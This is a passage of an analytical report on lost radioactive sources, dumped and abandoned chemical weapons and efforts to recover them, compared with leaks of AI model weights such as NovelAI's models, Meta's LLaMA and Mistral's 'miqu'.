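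At Lia, three men gathering firewood found two hot metal objects and kept them nearby overnight for warmth. These were the power sources of abandoned Soviet generators, which made electricity from the heat of radioactive decay. In Mayapuri, a scrap market in Delhi, dealers dismantled an irradiator that Delhi University had sold at auction. The Australian capsule, which was 8 millimetres long, fell out of a mining gauge during a lorry journey of about 1,400 kilometres. A search vehicle with radiation detectors found it by driving the route.

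The deadliest of these accidents are not always the best known. The IAEA's Goiânia report lists a 1984 accident in Morocco in which a radiography source, used to photograph the inside of metal parts, killed eight people, twice as many as died in Goiânia. Few people outside the field have heard of the Morocco accident, which involved no helicopter search and no glowing powder spread through a city.

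### Why people were hurt

Nobody in the table who took a source home or cut one open is known to have wanted to hurt anyone. In Goiânia, Juárez, Samut Prakarn and Mayapuri, people handled the equipment for its scrap value. Signs of danger made some sources more appealing. The blue glow in Goiânia made the powder look precious, and the heat at Lia made the sources useful on a cold night.

Attacks with radiation have killed few people. Johnston's Archive, an independent researcher's tally, lists 10 assaults on individuals, with 4 deaths and 84 injuries. The tally is not limited to attacks with lost or stolen sources, so those sources may account for fewer casualties. The toll may be low mainly because few people have tried such attacks. The record therefore gives little idea of how much harm a determined attacker could do with a strong source.

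Illness led to the discovery of the lost sources in Goiânia, Samut Prakarn, Lia and Mayapuri, and a chance alarm did so in Juárez. The Australian case is the only one in which people working with the device noticed the loss first. A contractor's staff unpacked the mining company's gauge and found the capsule missing, up to two weeks after it was lost. Illness is a slow warning because early radiation sickness looks like many other diseases, but it helps investigators find the source because the people who fall ill have been near it. A stolen AI model would not make its holder ill, and any victims could be in another country.

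A source too weak to make anyone ill quickly can end up unnoticed in a steel beam or a landfill, and, as with the plutonium at Palomares, nobody could trace a later cancer to it. The 42 deaths in the UN committee's count are therefore a minimum.

### What the IAEA's database counts

The Incident and Trafficking Database covers many more losses than the accident reports, but its published totals count incidents rather than injuries. They start in 1993, so they leave out Goiânia and Juárez. Of the 4,626 incidents up to the end of 2025, about 60% involved radioactive material other than nuclear material and 14% nuclear material, according to Physics Today. The rest involved contaminated or other material.

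The IAEA links 359 of the incidents, or 8%, to trafficking or malicious use. This category includes scams in which someone offers harmless material as radioactive, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*. States gave too little information to classify another 1,120 incidents. If all of those also involved trafficking or malicious use, the share would rise to 32%, but the true figure is probably much nearer 8%. In 2024, for example, Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported 3 likely cases of trafficking or malicious use among 147 incidents, with 21 undetermined.

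Nuclear Engineering International says that almost 55% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts happened during transport, and that the material has not been recovered "in more than 59% of those transport-related cases (about 400 incidents)". The 400 must be all the transport cases, not just the unresolved ones, because 55% of 730 is about 400, so about 240 remain unresolved. A later version of the Nuclear News article drops both figures and says only that the material is still missing "in many cases".

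Thefts during transport are rare compared with the number of shipments. The IAEA estimates that there are 20 million shipments a year, according to Nuclear News. At that volume, 400 thefts over 33 years would be about one for every 1.6 million shipments, though traffic was probably lighter in the 1990s and some thefts never reached the database.

Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in recorded incidents may only mean that states are reporting more. The total jumped in 2006 and 2007 because one state changed its reporting practice. It rose again from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, which the IAEA attributes to late reports of older incidents. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. Some of the other 111 may have had nothing to report, while others may have missed their losses or chosen not to report them, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals. The IAEA also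 does not know how many illegal sales succeeded, because buyers and sellers have no reason to disclose a sale that went as planned.

Even a conscientious state can report only the losses it knows about. Brazil's regulator learned only about 21 months later, when people were dying, that the Goiânia clinic had left its machine behind. If the two men had never gone looking for scrap, the source might have stayed in the ruins for years while official records showed it in the care of a licensed clinic.

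## What became of lost, dumped and abandoned chemical weapons?

In most losses of chemical weapons, armies deliberately threw munitions into the sea, buried them or left them behind in a retreat, often because destroying them would have been slow and dangerous. Fishermen, builders and bomb disposal crews have since been among the main victims. Theft played little part in most losses, and groups that set out to attack people with chemicals have mostly got them from other sources.

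### Dumped in the Baltic Sea

After the Second World War, the Allies dumped about 40,000 tonnes of German chemical munitions in the Baltic, mostly east of the Danish island of Bornholm. HELCOM, the Baltic countries' commission for protecting the sea, estimates that the munitions contained about 13,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Polskie Radio, the Polish public broadcaster, cites a later research project's estimate of 50,000 tonnes of munitions. Records don't show which figure is right, partly because some crews threw their cargo overboard before reaching the dumping areas.

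Bottom trawlers still bring up chemical agents from dumped munitions. According to HELCOM's *25 incidents of chemical munitions caught by fishermen in the Baltic Sea* (2004), most of the munitions netted in 2003 had corroded completely, leaving lumps of sulfur mustard, sneeze gas or tear gas. Lumps of old sulfur mustard can look like clay and can still burn anyone who touches them.

Baltic fishing crews reported 103 catches of chemical munitions in 1991, between 3 and 11 a year from 1995 to 2002, and 25 in 2003. After they reported only an empty bomb shell for 2008, HELCOM published *Catches of chemical munitions in the Baltic have ceased* (2009). Plenty of munitions remained, because at the 1991 rate of 5,378 kilograms a year, trawlers would need more than 7,000 years to remove 40,000 tonnes. Catches may have fallen because fewer boats trawled near the dumping areas, where fishing is legal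 but charts advise against it, or because crews stopped reporting them. In 2003 most crews threw the lumps they netted back into the sea, so another boat could have caught them again.

No reliable total exists for injuries. In 1985 Danish doctors reported in the *Lancet* that a group of fishermen exposed to leaking mustard shells had signs of genetic damage in their blood cells. In January 1997 a lump of mustard burned several crew members on a Polish trawler. The worst known accident happened on land in 1955, when a barrel washed up on a Polish beach and injured about 100 children from a summer camp. Deaths seem to have been rare, though any count would probably miss deaths from later cancers.

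### Left behind in China

Japanese troops buried or abandoned large numbers of chemical munitions in China at the end of World War II. By 2017 search teams had found about 56,000 items at more than 90 places, and an estimated 330,000 more lay at Haerbaling in Jilin Province (OPCW, 2017). Washinmura's *Two Japanese Injured Handling Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (2026) reports that the Japanese and Chinese governments had destroyed about 118,000 by March 2025. That is less than a third of the two 2017 figures combined, and people keep finding more.

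China Daily, a state newspaper, complains that Japan has never given a full account of where the weapons are. Japan may be unable to, because troops hiding illegal weapons from an advancing enemy had little reason to record where they put them.

On 4 August 2003, builders in the north-eastern city of Qiqihar dug up five metal drums and broke at least one, spilling oily liquid into the soil. Someone sold the drums for scrap, and lorries carried the contaminated soil to other parts of the city. The liquid was mustard agent, which usually takes hours to raise blisters, so it had spread widely before anyone understood what it was. One man died and more than 40 people were injured. As in Goiânia, people moved the drums through the city because the metal was worth money and nobody recognised the contents.

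China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that abandoned Japanese weapons have caused more than 2,000 casualties in China since the war, which would be about 25 a year. The ministry calls its statistics incomplete and has not separated deaths from injuries. It also has a reason to emphasise the harm, since it is pressing Japan to clean up faster. But the figure could be too low, because officials might never have recorded cases such as a farmer with unexplained blisters in the 1950s. Trained workers have also been hurt, including two Japanese workers injured by a leaking shell at a disposal site in Jilin in May 2026.

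### Forgotten under Washington

During the First World War, the US Army developed and tested chemical weapons at American University in Washington, D.C. Soldiers buried some of the leftover weapons nearby, and developers later built the wealthy neighbourhood of Spring Valley on top. Residents had no reason to think about the weapons until 1993, when a contractor digging a utility trench hit buried shells.

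The Army removed 141 items, 43 of which contained traces of chemical agents, according to The Eagle's *Restoration plans persist in cleanup of former World War I chemical weapons* (2024). In June 1995 the Army formally decided that no further action was necessary, but the city's health department challenged that decision in 1996 with new information. The Army Corps of Engineers then investigated Glenbrook Road and recovered more than 600 items, 14 of which contained agent, according to FEMA, the US emergency management agency.

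A great deal remained in the ground even after that. The Corps later demolished a house on the same road and dug beneath it inside a sealed enclosure. WTOP's *WWI chemical weapons cleanup completed at Northwest DC site* (2021) says this property yielded 556 munition items, 23 of them filled with agent, along with 53 intact glass containers of agent and 7,500 tons of contaminated soil. Seven workers fell ill during the dig in 2017. The teams also tested 1,632 properties for arsenic, an ingredient of some of the agents, and found high levels at 177, according to DCist, a local news site.

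The three digs recovered about 1,300 items in total, so the Army had declared the job finished after removing roughly a tenth of them. Items may not have been counted the same way each time, but the error was clearly large. The Army knew who had buried the weapons and roughly where, and it could search in peacetime with ample money. It went wrong because it had no inventory from which to work out how much was left. Nobody has firmly linked a resident's death to the weapons.

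### Iraq's old shells and rockets

Iraq made thousands of tonnes of chemical agents during its war with Iran in the 1980s. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors destroyed most of what remained, but many shells and rockets were still scattered around the country when the United States invaded in 2003. In a 2014 investigation for the *New York Times*, C. J. Chivers reported that American and allied Iraqi troops had found about 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011. Sarin or mustard from these munitions had injured at least 17 Americans and seven Iraqi police officers.

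Many of the injured were bomb disposal technicians who thought they were handling ordinary explosives. The American government kept most of the incidents secret, so some soldiers received poor care, and others went to work without knowing the risk. After Chivers published his reporting, the Pentagon disclosed that more than 600 service members had told military medical staff they might have been exposed. Some were probably mistaken, but the difference between 17 and 600 shows that a casualty count depends heavily on who asks.

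In June 2014 Islamic State, the jihadist group then overrunning northern Iraq, captured the former chemical weapons complex at Al Muthanna, north-west of Baghdad. Iraq told the UN that it could no longer guard the site. One bunker held about 2,500 rockets filled with sarin before 1991, and another held contaminated shells and containers that had once stored mustard. The US State Department said the complex contained nothing of military value. Inspectors had sealed the damaged bunkers because the contents were too dangerous to remove, and leaks would also have endangered anyone who tried to steal them. There is no public evidence that Islamic State used any of the rockets.

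### Syria's hidden stock

Syrian officials hid chemical weapons from inspectors long before the state lost custody of them. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the treaty banning such weapons in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The government declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to the OPCW (2023), and other countries helped destroy them.

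Syria's declaration had large gaps. Al-Bab (2020), a website about Arab politics, reports that the government at one point claimed to have used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of mustard for research, which needs only tiny amounts. Officials also had trouble accounting for about 2,000 munitions. *Syria* (2014), from The Trench, a specialist blog on chemical disarmament, also reports a claim that Syria had destroyed 200 tonnes of mustard in March 2013, before inspectors could watch. Government forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, so Syria had either kept some of its stock or made more.

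As with Iran's uranium, inspectors did not know where the weapons were, but the government presumably did. That changed when Assad fell in December 2024. Israel bombed known stocks, and the new authorities inherited weapons that his officials had hidden. By May 2026, 19 of the inspectors' 26 questions about the original declaration were still open, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). More than 100 locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared might have been involved in the programme, and inspectors had visited just over 20.

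Evidence can easily disappear even when a government cooperates, as happened at a site near Aleppo. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told OPCW inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders there. The visit depended on security conditions, and inspectors did not arrive until late January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone, and someone had emptied more than a dozen large containers meant for chemical ingredients. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the site on 24 December and had reportedly ended up at a local scrapyard, where inspectors found pieces that might have come from them. Cylinders concerned the OPCW because it had just concluded that a government helicopter probably dropped one full of chlorine on the town of Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring at least 35 people.

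In May 2026 Syrian teams working with the inspectors made a much larger find of more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, as well as ingredients for sarin, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014.

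Those bombs were less dangerous than they sound. The American representative described them as empty at a Security Council meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). They were important evidence that Assad's government had lied, but a thief would probably have gained more from the sarin ingredients. Ibrahim (2026), writing for Syria's state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that inspectors also identified suspected production equipment in early November. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect Syria's declaration ever to be completely accurate.

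### Did attackers use lost weapons or make their own?

The deadliest chemical attacks in Syria came from a government using its own weapons. Insurgents and terrorists had to get theirs elsewhere, and the table lists the main examples.

| Attack | Group | Source of the chemical | Known casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | Made its own sarin | 8 dead, hundreds ill |
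| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | Made its own sarin | At least 13 dead, thousands sought treatment |
| Baghdad roadside bomb, 2004 | Iraqi insurgents | An old Iraqi sarin shell | 2 soldiers treated |
| Chlorine lorry bombs, Iraq, 2006–07 | Al-Qaeda in Iraq | Industrial chlorine | Hundreds ill, with most deaths due to the explosions |
| Marea, Syria, 2015 | Islamic State | Probably made its own mustard | An infant probably killed, several people injured |
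| Taza Khurmatu, Iraq, 2016 | Islamic State | Made its own mustard | At least 1 child dead, hundreds injured |

The only attack in the table that used a lost military weapon was the least harmful. The sarin shell in the Baghdad bomb was designed to mix two ingredients in flight, so exploding it beside a road produced little sarin. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons, thought the bombers probably did not know it was a chemical shell, and they seem to have wanted it for its explosive.

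Age had weakened much of Iraq's sarin, but that does not fully explain its absence from the table. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that the CIA had bought more than 400 sarin rockets from an Iraqi seller in 2005 and 2006, and that some of the sarin was purer than experts had expected. The seller therefore had hundreds of chemical rockets during a violent insurgency, but as far as anyone knows, no insurgent fired them. The seller may have preferred money, or the insurgents who would have used the rockets may never have learned that they existed.

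Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had no military stock to steal, so it made its own sarin. It had rich members, trained chemists and companies that could buy supplies without attracting much attention. Its chemists began working on sarin in 1993, and the group first killed people with it in June 1994. But its large production plant never worked properly, and the group used impure sarin and released it crudely in the Tokyo attack. The attack would probably have killed many more people if the group had captured a military stock in good condition and known how to use it.

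Islamic State had captured old chemical weapons and also Mosul, a large city with university laboratories and industrial supplies. It made mustard there, according to a UN team that investigated its crimes. The group also had people with relevant experience, including a man known as Abu Malik, who had worked at Al Muthanna under Saddam Hussein. He may have been more useful to Islamic State than all the rockets in the bunker. He died in an American airstrike in January 2015.

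These cases suggest that capable people who knew how to make chemical weapons have been more dangerous than people who had old stocks they did not understand. But most of those stocks were decades old, so the cases do not establish that knowing how to make a weapon is generally more dangerous than having a stock. A fresh stock could save a group the steps that Aum struggled with. The best evidence for this is the chlorine attacks in Iraq. Al-Qaeda in Iraq used chlorine repeatedly without having to make anything, because it was available in large containers and ready to use.

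The marginal harm of a lost stock therefore depends heavily on who gets it. Suppose a successful attack would kill 100 people. A group as capable as Aum might have a 50% chance of success with its own sarin and a 60% chance with a stolen stock, so the theft would add 10 expected deaths. For a bomber who thinks the shell is an ordinary explosive, the chance might rise from zero to 1%, adding one expected death. A group that can handle a chemical weapon but cannot make one might go from 5% to 40%, adding 35. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a moderately skilled group may be the most worrying recipient. The example leaves out that a large stock might also make each attack deadlier.

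A stock of chemical weapons can run out, and police or soldiers can seize it. The recipe can still be used afterwards, but using it takes skill, purchases and a place to work, all of which give the authorities a chance to intervene. They may still fail to prevent an attack. Japanese police had found chemical traces of sarin production near Aum's compound months before the Tokyo attack, and were preparing to raid the group when it struck.

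A stolen AI model would be ready to use, like a filled chemical shell, but its holder could also use it repeatedly and give copies to others.

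## How do states find and recover lost nuclear and chemical materials?

Governments have had most success with material they moved or destroyed before anyone could steal it. Securing and recovering material has four stages: gathering it into fewer and safer places, noticing when some is missing, searching for it, and disposing of it. National governments do nearly all of this under their own laws. The IAEA and the OPCW can inspect where states have signed treaties that allow it, but they have no police or troops, so a state can refuse their inspectors entry for years.

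### Moving material before someone steals it

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left nuclear weapons in four countries and bomb material in many poorly guarded buildings. The US Congress responded with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar after the senators who sponsored it. The programme let the Pentagon spend defence money on securing or destroying weapons in other countries, with their consent. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent all their Soviet nuclear warheads to Russia.

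The programme's best-known operation, Project Sapphire, began in 1993, when Vitaly Mette, director of the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan, offered to sell about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Andy Weber, an American diplomat. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, the uranium was left over from a submarine project that ended in 1981, and Moscow had apparently forgotten about it. Weber visited the plant in March 1994 with a nuclear engineer and found the uranium in a building secured with an old padlock. Tests showed it was 90% uranium-235.

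Kazakhstan's president did not object to the Americans taking the uranium. DTRA's *Project Sapphire After Action Report* describes a team of 31, including 25 technicians from an Energy Department contractor. The team worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, for four weeks to pack the uranium into 448 containers (National Security Archive, 2014). The Air Force then flew it to the United States. The 581 kilograms amounted to about 21 significant quantities and weighed more than 75 times as much as all the uranium in the best-known smuggling seizures. The United States is thought to have paid Kazakhstan tens of millions of dollars, but nobody has confirmed the figure.

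No one can know whether anyone would have stolen the uranium if it had stayed. The Americans found crates of beryllium, a metal that can be used in warheads, addressed to Tehran but never sent. This suggests that Iran had dealt with the plant, though not that it knew about the uranium.

War cut off a physics institute in Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, in the early 1990s. When Russian inspectors reached it in 1997, its highly enriched uranium was gone. Estimates of the missing amount run up to about 2 kilograms, and nobody has publicly accounted for it.

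For 2013, the US government requested about $880 million for Nunn-Lugar and related programmes in the former Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. American diplomats had warned in a 1994 embassy cable that two Russian weapons laboratories had not paid their workers for three months, and some of the funding for later programmes was meant to keep weapons scientists from selling what they knew. The programmes depended on continued consent, and Russia ended most of this cooperation by the end of 2014.

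Removing a disused radioactive source is a smaller job. In May 2026 a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory removed a cobalt-60 source from an old American radiotherapy machine in Guatemala, according to NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and materials. Guatemalan agencies provided guards and local transport, and the American military flew the source to secure storage in the United States. Los Alamos has run similar collections since the 1990s, mostly inside the United States, and has recovered more than 40,000 sources. If the clinics in Goiânia and Juárez had handed their unused machines to such a programme, the scrap collectors could not have taken them.

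### Noticing that something is missing

The IAEA sets deadlines, called timeliness goals, for detecting that a state has diverted nuclear material. The goals are based on how long the state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The goal is one month for unirradiated highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for the same materials inside spent reactor fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. A state with everything ready could turn highly enriched uranium or plutonium metal into components within 10 days, which is sooner than the one-month goal. Weekly inspections would narrow that gap but require roughly four times the effort.

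These goals apply only to material that inspectors know about. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor in eastern Syria, which Bashar al-Assad's government had never declared. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) recounts that the government denied everything, obstructed the investigation and cleared the site. In 2011 the IAEA's board formally found Syria in breach of its obligations, but Assad still did not cooperate.

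On 17 July 2026, the Syrian government that replaced Assad's wrote to the IAEA about another undeclared site. In August, inspectors verified fuel rods there containing about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). If the rods were made for the Deir el-Zour reactor, they had probably existed since about 2007, roughly nineteen years before inspectors verified them. The IAEA's goal is to detect diversion of declared material of this kind within one year.

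The rods contain about 520 kilograms of uranium-235, almost exactly as much as the uranium from Ulba contained. They are far less useful to a thief, because that uranium-235 is spread through 73 tonnes of metal. To make weapons material from the rods, a thief would need either an enrichment plant, or a working reactor and a way to extract plutonium from the spent fuel.

Foreign intelligence services may have known about the uranium first. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been watching a suspected storage site in Syria for two years, but American officials thought the material was uranium oxide, a powder, until inspectors went inside and found metal rods.

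The uranium remains in Syria under IAEA surveillance, and Syria's foreign minister has suggested using it in a civilian nuclear programme. In September, the EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that Syria had filed the accounts it owed for the material. But the board still has no public explanation of where the uranium came from. In the *UK statement to the September 2026 IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), the UK government asks the agency to pursue one.

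Radioactive sources have weaker rules. In 2003, IAEA members approved a code of conduct that asks each state to keep a register of its most dangerous sources, guard them, and be able to search for missing ones. More than 140 states have said they will follow the code, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors. It also depends on owners telling the regulator what they have done with a source. Brazil's licensing rules required this in 1985, but the clinic in Goiânia ignored them.

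### Searching

The United States set up its Nuclear Emergency Search Team after an extortionist threatened Boston with a nuclear bomb in 1974. The threat was a hoax, but it showed that the government had no specialists ready to look for a real bomb. The team, now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, draws scientists and detection equipment from the national laboratories. It can work abroad only if the host government agrees.

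The US Nuclear Emergency Search Team's first large search was in Canada in 1978, after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over the Northwest Territories. American and Canadian teams searched about 124,000 square kilometres from the air and on foot. Conditions were unusually good because the debris was highly radioactive and easy to see against the snow. The teams still recovered no more than about 1% of the reactor's fuel, because most of it had scattered as fine particles. Canada billed the Soviet Union about 6 million Canadian dollars under a treaty on damage by space objects, and accepted 3 million.

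In 2023, searchers in Australia found a tiny radioactive capsule that had fallen somewhere along a known road. Searchers at Tybee knew roughly where a bomb, a much larger object, had been lost, but they failed to find it because it was under the seabed. Radiation detectors are therefore most useful when other evidence has narrowed the search and nothing thick lies between the detector and the source.

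In Syria, searches for chemical weapons have relied heavily on witnesses, whose information goes out of date. The OPCW advised Syrian officials not to move the cylinders that witnesses had reported near Aleppo, but somebody took them to a scrapyard before the inspectors arrived (OPCW, 2026).

### Destroying what is left, and paying for it

Nuclear material is hard to destroy but fairly easy to make unusable in bombs. Plants can dilute highly enriched uranium with natural or depleted uranium until it is useful only as reactor fuel. Under a 1993 deal, Russia spent twenty years diluting 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled warheads, about 860 times the amount from Ulba. American power companies bought the fuel, so the arrangement had no net cost to the taxpayer, according to the National Security Archive.

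Old mustard gas has no commercial value, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has to specify who pays for dealing with it. The table summarises OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, including its verification annex.

| Category | What it covers | Who must act and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stockpile | Weapons that are neither old nor abandoned | The state that holds them, which normally also pays for inspection |
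| Old weapons | Made before 1925, or made from 1925 to 1946 and too deteriorated to use | The state where they lie, which may treat those from before 1925 as toxic waste |
| Abandoned weapons | Left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without its consent | The state that left them, with cooperation from the host |
| Exempted weapons | Buried on a state's own territory before 1977 and still there, or dumped at sea before 1985 | Nobody, unless a state chooses to |

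The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states choose not to declare chemical weapons that were buried on their territory before 1977 and remain buried, or that were dumped at sea before 1985. This exemption covers the Baltic dumps. It also gives governments a reason to leave buried shells alone, since digging them up brings a duty to declare and destroy them. An old weapon can also count as abandoned if a state left it in another country without that country's consent. Japan's shells in China are both old and abandoned, so Japan has to pay to destroy them.

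The Chemical Weapons Convention worked well, though slowly, for the weapons that states declared. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The original deadline was 2007, with extensions possible until 2012. In 1985 the US Army had expected to destroy its own stockpile by 1994 for $1.7 billion. It finished 29 years later than planned and spent roughly $40 billion, or about $1.4 million per tonne. Part of the delay arose because residents near the depots opposed burning nerve agents and persuaded Congress to require other methods at some sites.

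Inspectors could verify this destruction because each owner had listed its weapons and kept them in guarded depots, but they could not confirm that the lists were complete. For example, the 2023 milestone did not include the bombs that Assad's officials had hidden.

There was no such list for the shells Japan abandoned in China. The main target date for destroying them has slipped from 2007 to 2012, then to 2016, 2022 and 2027, and China complains of four postponements, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025). Under the current plan, set out in OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022), Japan has until the end of 2027 to destroy everything at Haerbaling, the largest burial site, and the weapons stored elsewhere that it had declared by the end of 2022. For Weijin, another site in Jilin Province,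 the plan's only deadline is "as early as possible", and it gives no completion date for digging up weapons at several other places.

In *Statement*, Michii (2026) told the OPCW's governing council on Japan's behalf that Japan had declared 183,133 items by the end of February 2026 and destroyed 149,378 of them, or 82%. Japan had destroyed about 31,000 of these since March 2025. At that pace, more than three times the average since destruction began in 2010, it would destroy the remaining declared items in about a year.

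The declared items are only part of the problem. If the 2017 estimates were right, there were about 386,000 items in total, and Japan has destroyed nearly two-fifths of them. Destroying the rest would take about seven more years at the recent pace, well beyond 2027. Search teams also keep finding new sites. They knew of about 90 in 2017, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now counts more than 120. Japan says it spent 6.8% less on the work in 2025 than in 2024. The faster destruction suggests it got more done for the money, but China has asked for more effort to find the undiscovered shells.

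### Did recovery depend on decay, scarcity or detectability?

The argument that AI is different assumes that these three properties made recovery workable. The table compares that assumption with the cases above.

| Case | Role of decay, scarcity and detectability | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium from Kazakhstan | Scarcity made removal worthwhile; decay and detectors did not help | A plant director who wanted to sell, a willing president, money |
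| Cobalt source from Guatemala | Decay had probably weakened it; detectors were not needed to find it | A cooperative owner, American transport and storage |
| Cosmos 954 | Radiation guided the search, but teams found at most about 1% of the fuel | Aircraft, snow cover and Canada's cooperation |
| Syria's uranium | Scarcity limited it to one known stock; detectors did not reveal it | The fall of Assad and a government that chose to report |
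| Declared chemical stockpiles | Scarcity let inspectors count the stock down to zero; decay mattered little | Inventories, a treaty, tens of billions of dollars |
| Japanese shells in China | Corrosion made shells more dangerous to handle; metal detectors helped find some | Japan's duty to pay; poor records caused much of the delay |

Decay is the least reliable safeguard against lost materials. Uranium-235 barely decays on any human timescale. A cobalt-60 source loses about 93% of its radioactivity in twenty years, so a forgotten machine containing one would be much safer if nobody opened it until then. But strong sources start with so much radioactivity that an old one can still kill, as the seven-year-old source in Juárez might easily have done. Time may weaken the agent in a chemical shell while also corroding the casing, which makes the shell less useful to an attacker but more likely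 to injure the person who digs it up.

Detectability mattered most for lost radioactive sources. Without radiation detectors, nobody would have found the Australian capsule or mapped the caesium in Goiânia. Detectability has helped much less with weapons and bomb material. Mette's offer led the Americans to the uranium at Ulba, a fisherman saw where the fourth Palomares bomb fell, and the IAEA learned from a letter from Damascus about 73 tonnes of metal that its inspectors had failed for years to find.

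Cooperation mattered more than any detector in most of these cases, and it was often a matter of luck. As far as we know, Mette approached an American first. Syria reported its uranium only after a civil war brought down the government that had hidden it. In Iran, the inspectors have good instruments and a fairly precise figure for the uranium they are looking for, but they have made no progress without access.

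The sample is also biased towards successes. Governments announce the sources they remove and the weapons they destroy, but have much less reason to publicise a search that found nothing. Removal programmes can measure how much material they removed but not how many thefts this prevented, and some of the money was probably spent on material that nobody would have stolen.

Scarcity did little to help anyone find lost material, but it made recovery worth the trouble. Iran could not easily have replaced the uranium at Ulba, and once the Americans had flown it out, Mette had none left to sell to anyone else. A developer who recovered a stolen AI model could not be sure that the thief had no copies left to sell.

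## Which AI models have already left their owners' control?

The public record of lost AI models is short and begins in 2022. At least three developers have lost control of complete weights they meant to keep private or share only with selected people, and none recovered them. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a complete frontier model. Most of the other known cases involve trade secrets, unauthorised use of hosted models, or distillation. So far, stolen passwords and keys have caused more documented harm to the public than stolen weights.

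### Leaks of complete weights

NovelAI, a small American company, sells subscriptions to AI tools that write stories and draw pictures. On 6 October 2022, three days after it launched its image generator, intruders broke into its code repositories. A torrent of the company's source code and image models soon appeared on 4chan, letting people download the files from one another. NovelAI announced the breach but mentioned only software and source code. Users confirmed that the leaked models were genuine by using them to reproduce pictures from the paid service almost exactly.

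The leak ended NovelAI's exclusive control of its product, though nobody has published an estimate of the lost sales. It probably added little danger for anyone else, because NovelAI had built its models by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model that anyone could already download. The leaked files mostly offered a better anime style. Hobbyists then blended the leaked weights into their own models, and many users of those blends probably didn't know they contained stolen material.

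Meta lost control of LLaMA without a break-in. A torrent of the model appeared about a week after the company announced it on 24 February 2023, so the leaker was probably one of the researchers Meta had approved, or someone who had got the files from one. The model's four sizes have about 117 billion weights in total. At two bytes per weight, that is about 235 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Training the largest size alone took about a million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, according to Meta's technical paper. At a rental price of one or two dollars per chip-hour, anyone who downloaded the torrent avoided one to two million dollars in training costs.

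Meta easily noticed the leak of its LLaMA models. One user even proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own download page, and the stated reason was to save the company bandwidth. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or download tools, but a torrent has no central host to send one to. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smaller models on a laptop.

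In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warning that criminals could use the leaked model for spam, fraud and malware. The warning was reasonable, but it is hard to link any particular crime to the leaked copies, because you usually can't tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, that almost anyone could download, and the leaked version lost most of its appeal.

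The third leak came through a customer of Mistral, a French developer. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a Mistral model. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, which may be how Mistral knew where it had come from. He did not demand its removal, but commented on the page, suggesting that the uploader credit Mistral.

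Mistral had little reason to worry because it had built the leaked model on Llama 2 and already had better ones. Nobody has documented any harm from miqu. Still, the leak shows how little protection a developer has once it gives the file to someone else, since even perfect security on Mistral's own servers would not have prevented it.

A developer can also lose control of a model by publishing it too early. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released the weights of WizardLM-2, then withdrew them almost at once because it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the files uploaded them elsewhere. This was a release error, not a theft, but Microsoft's attempt to recall the model failed, as Meta's had.

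### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the NovelAI case unless the finding covers only the most capable general-purpose models or uses "confirmed" in a strict sense. NovelAI did not say in its announcement that the intruders had taken weights.

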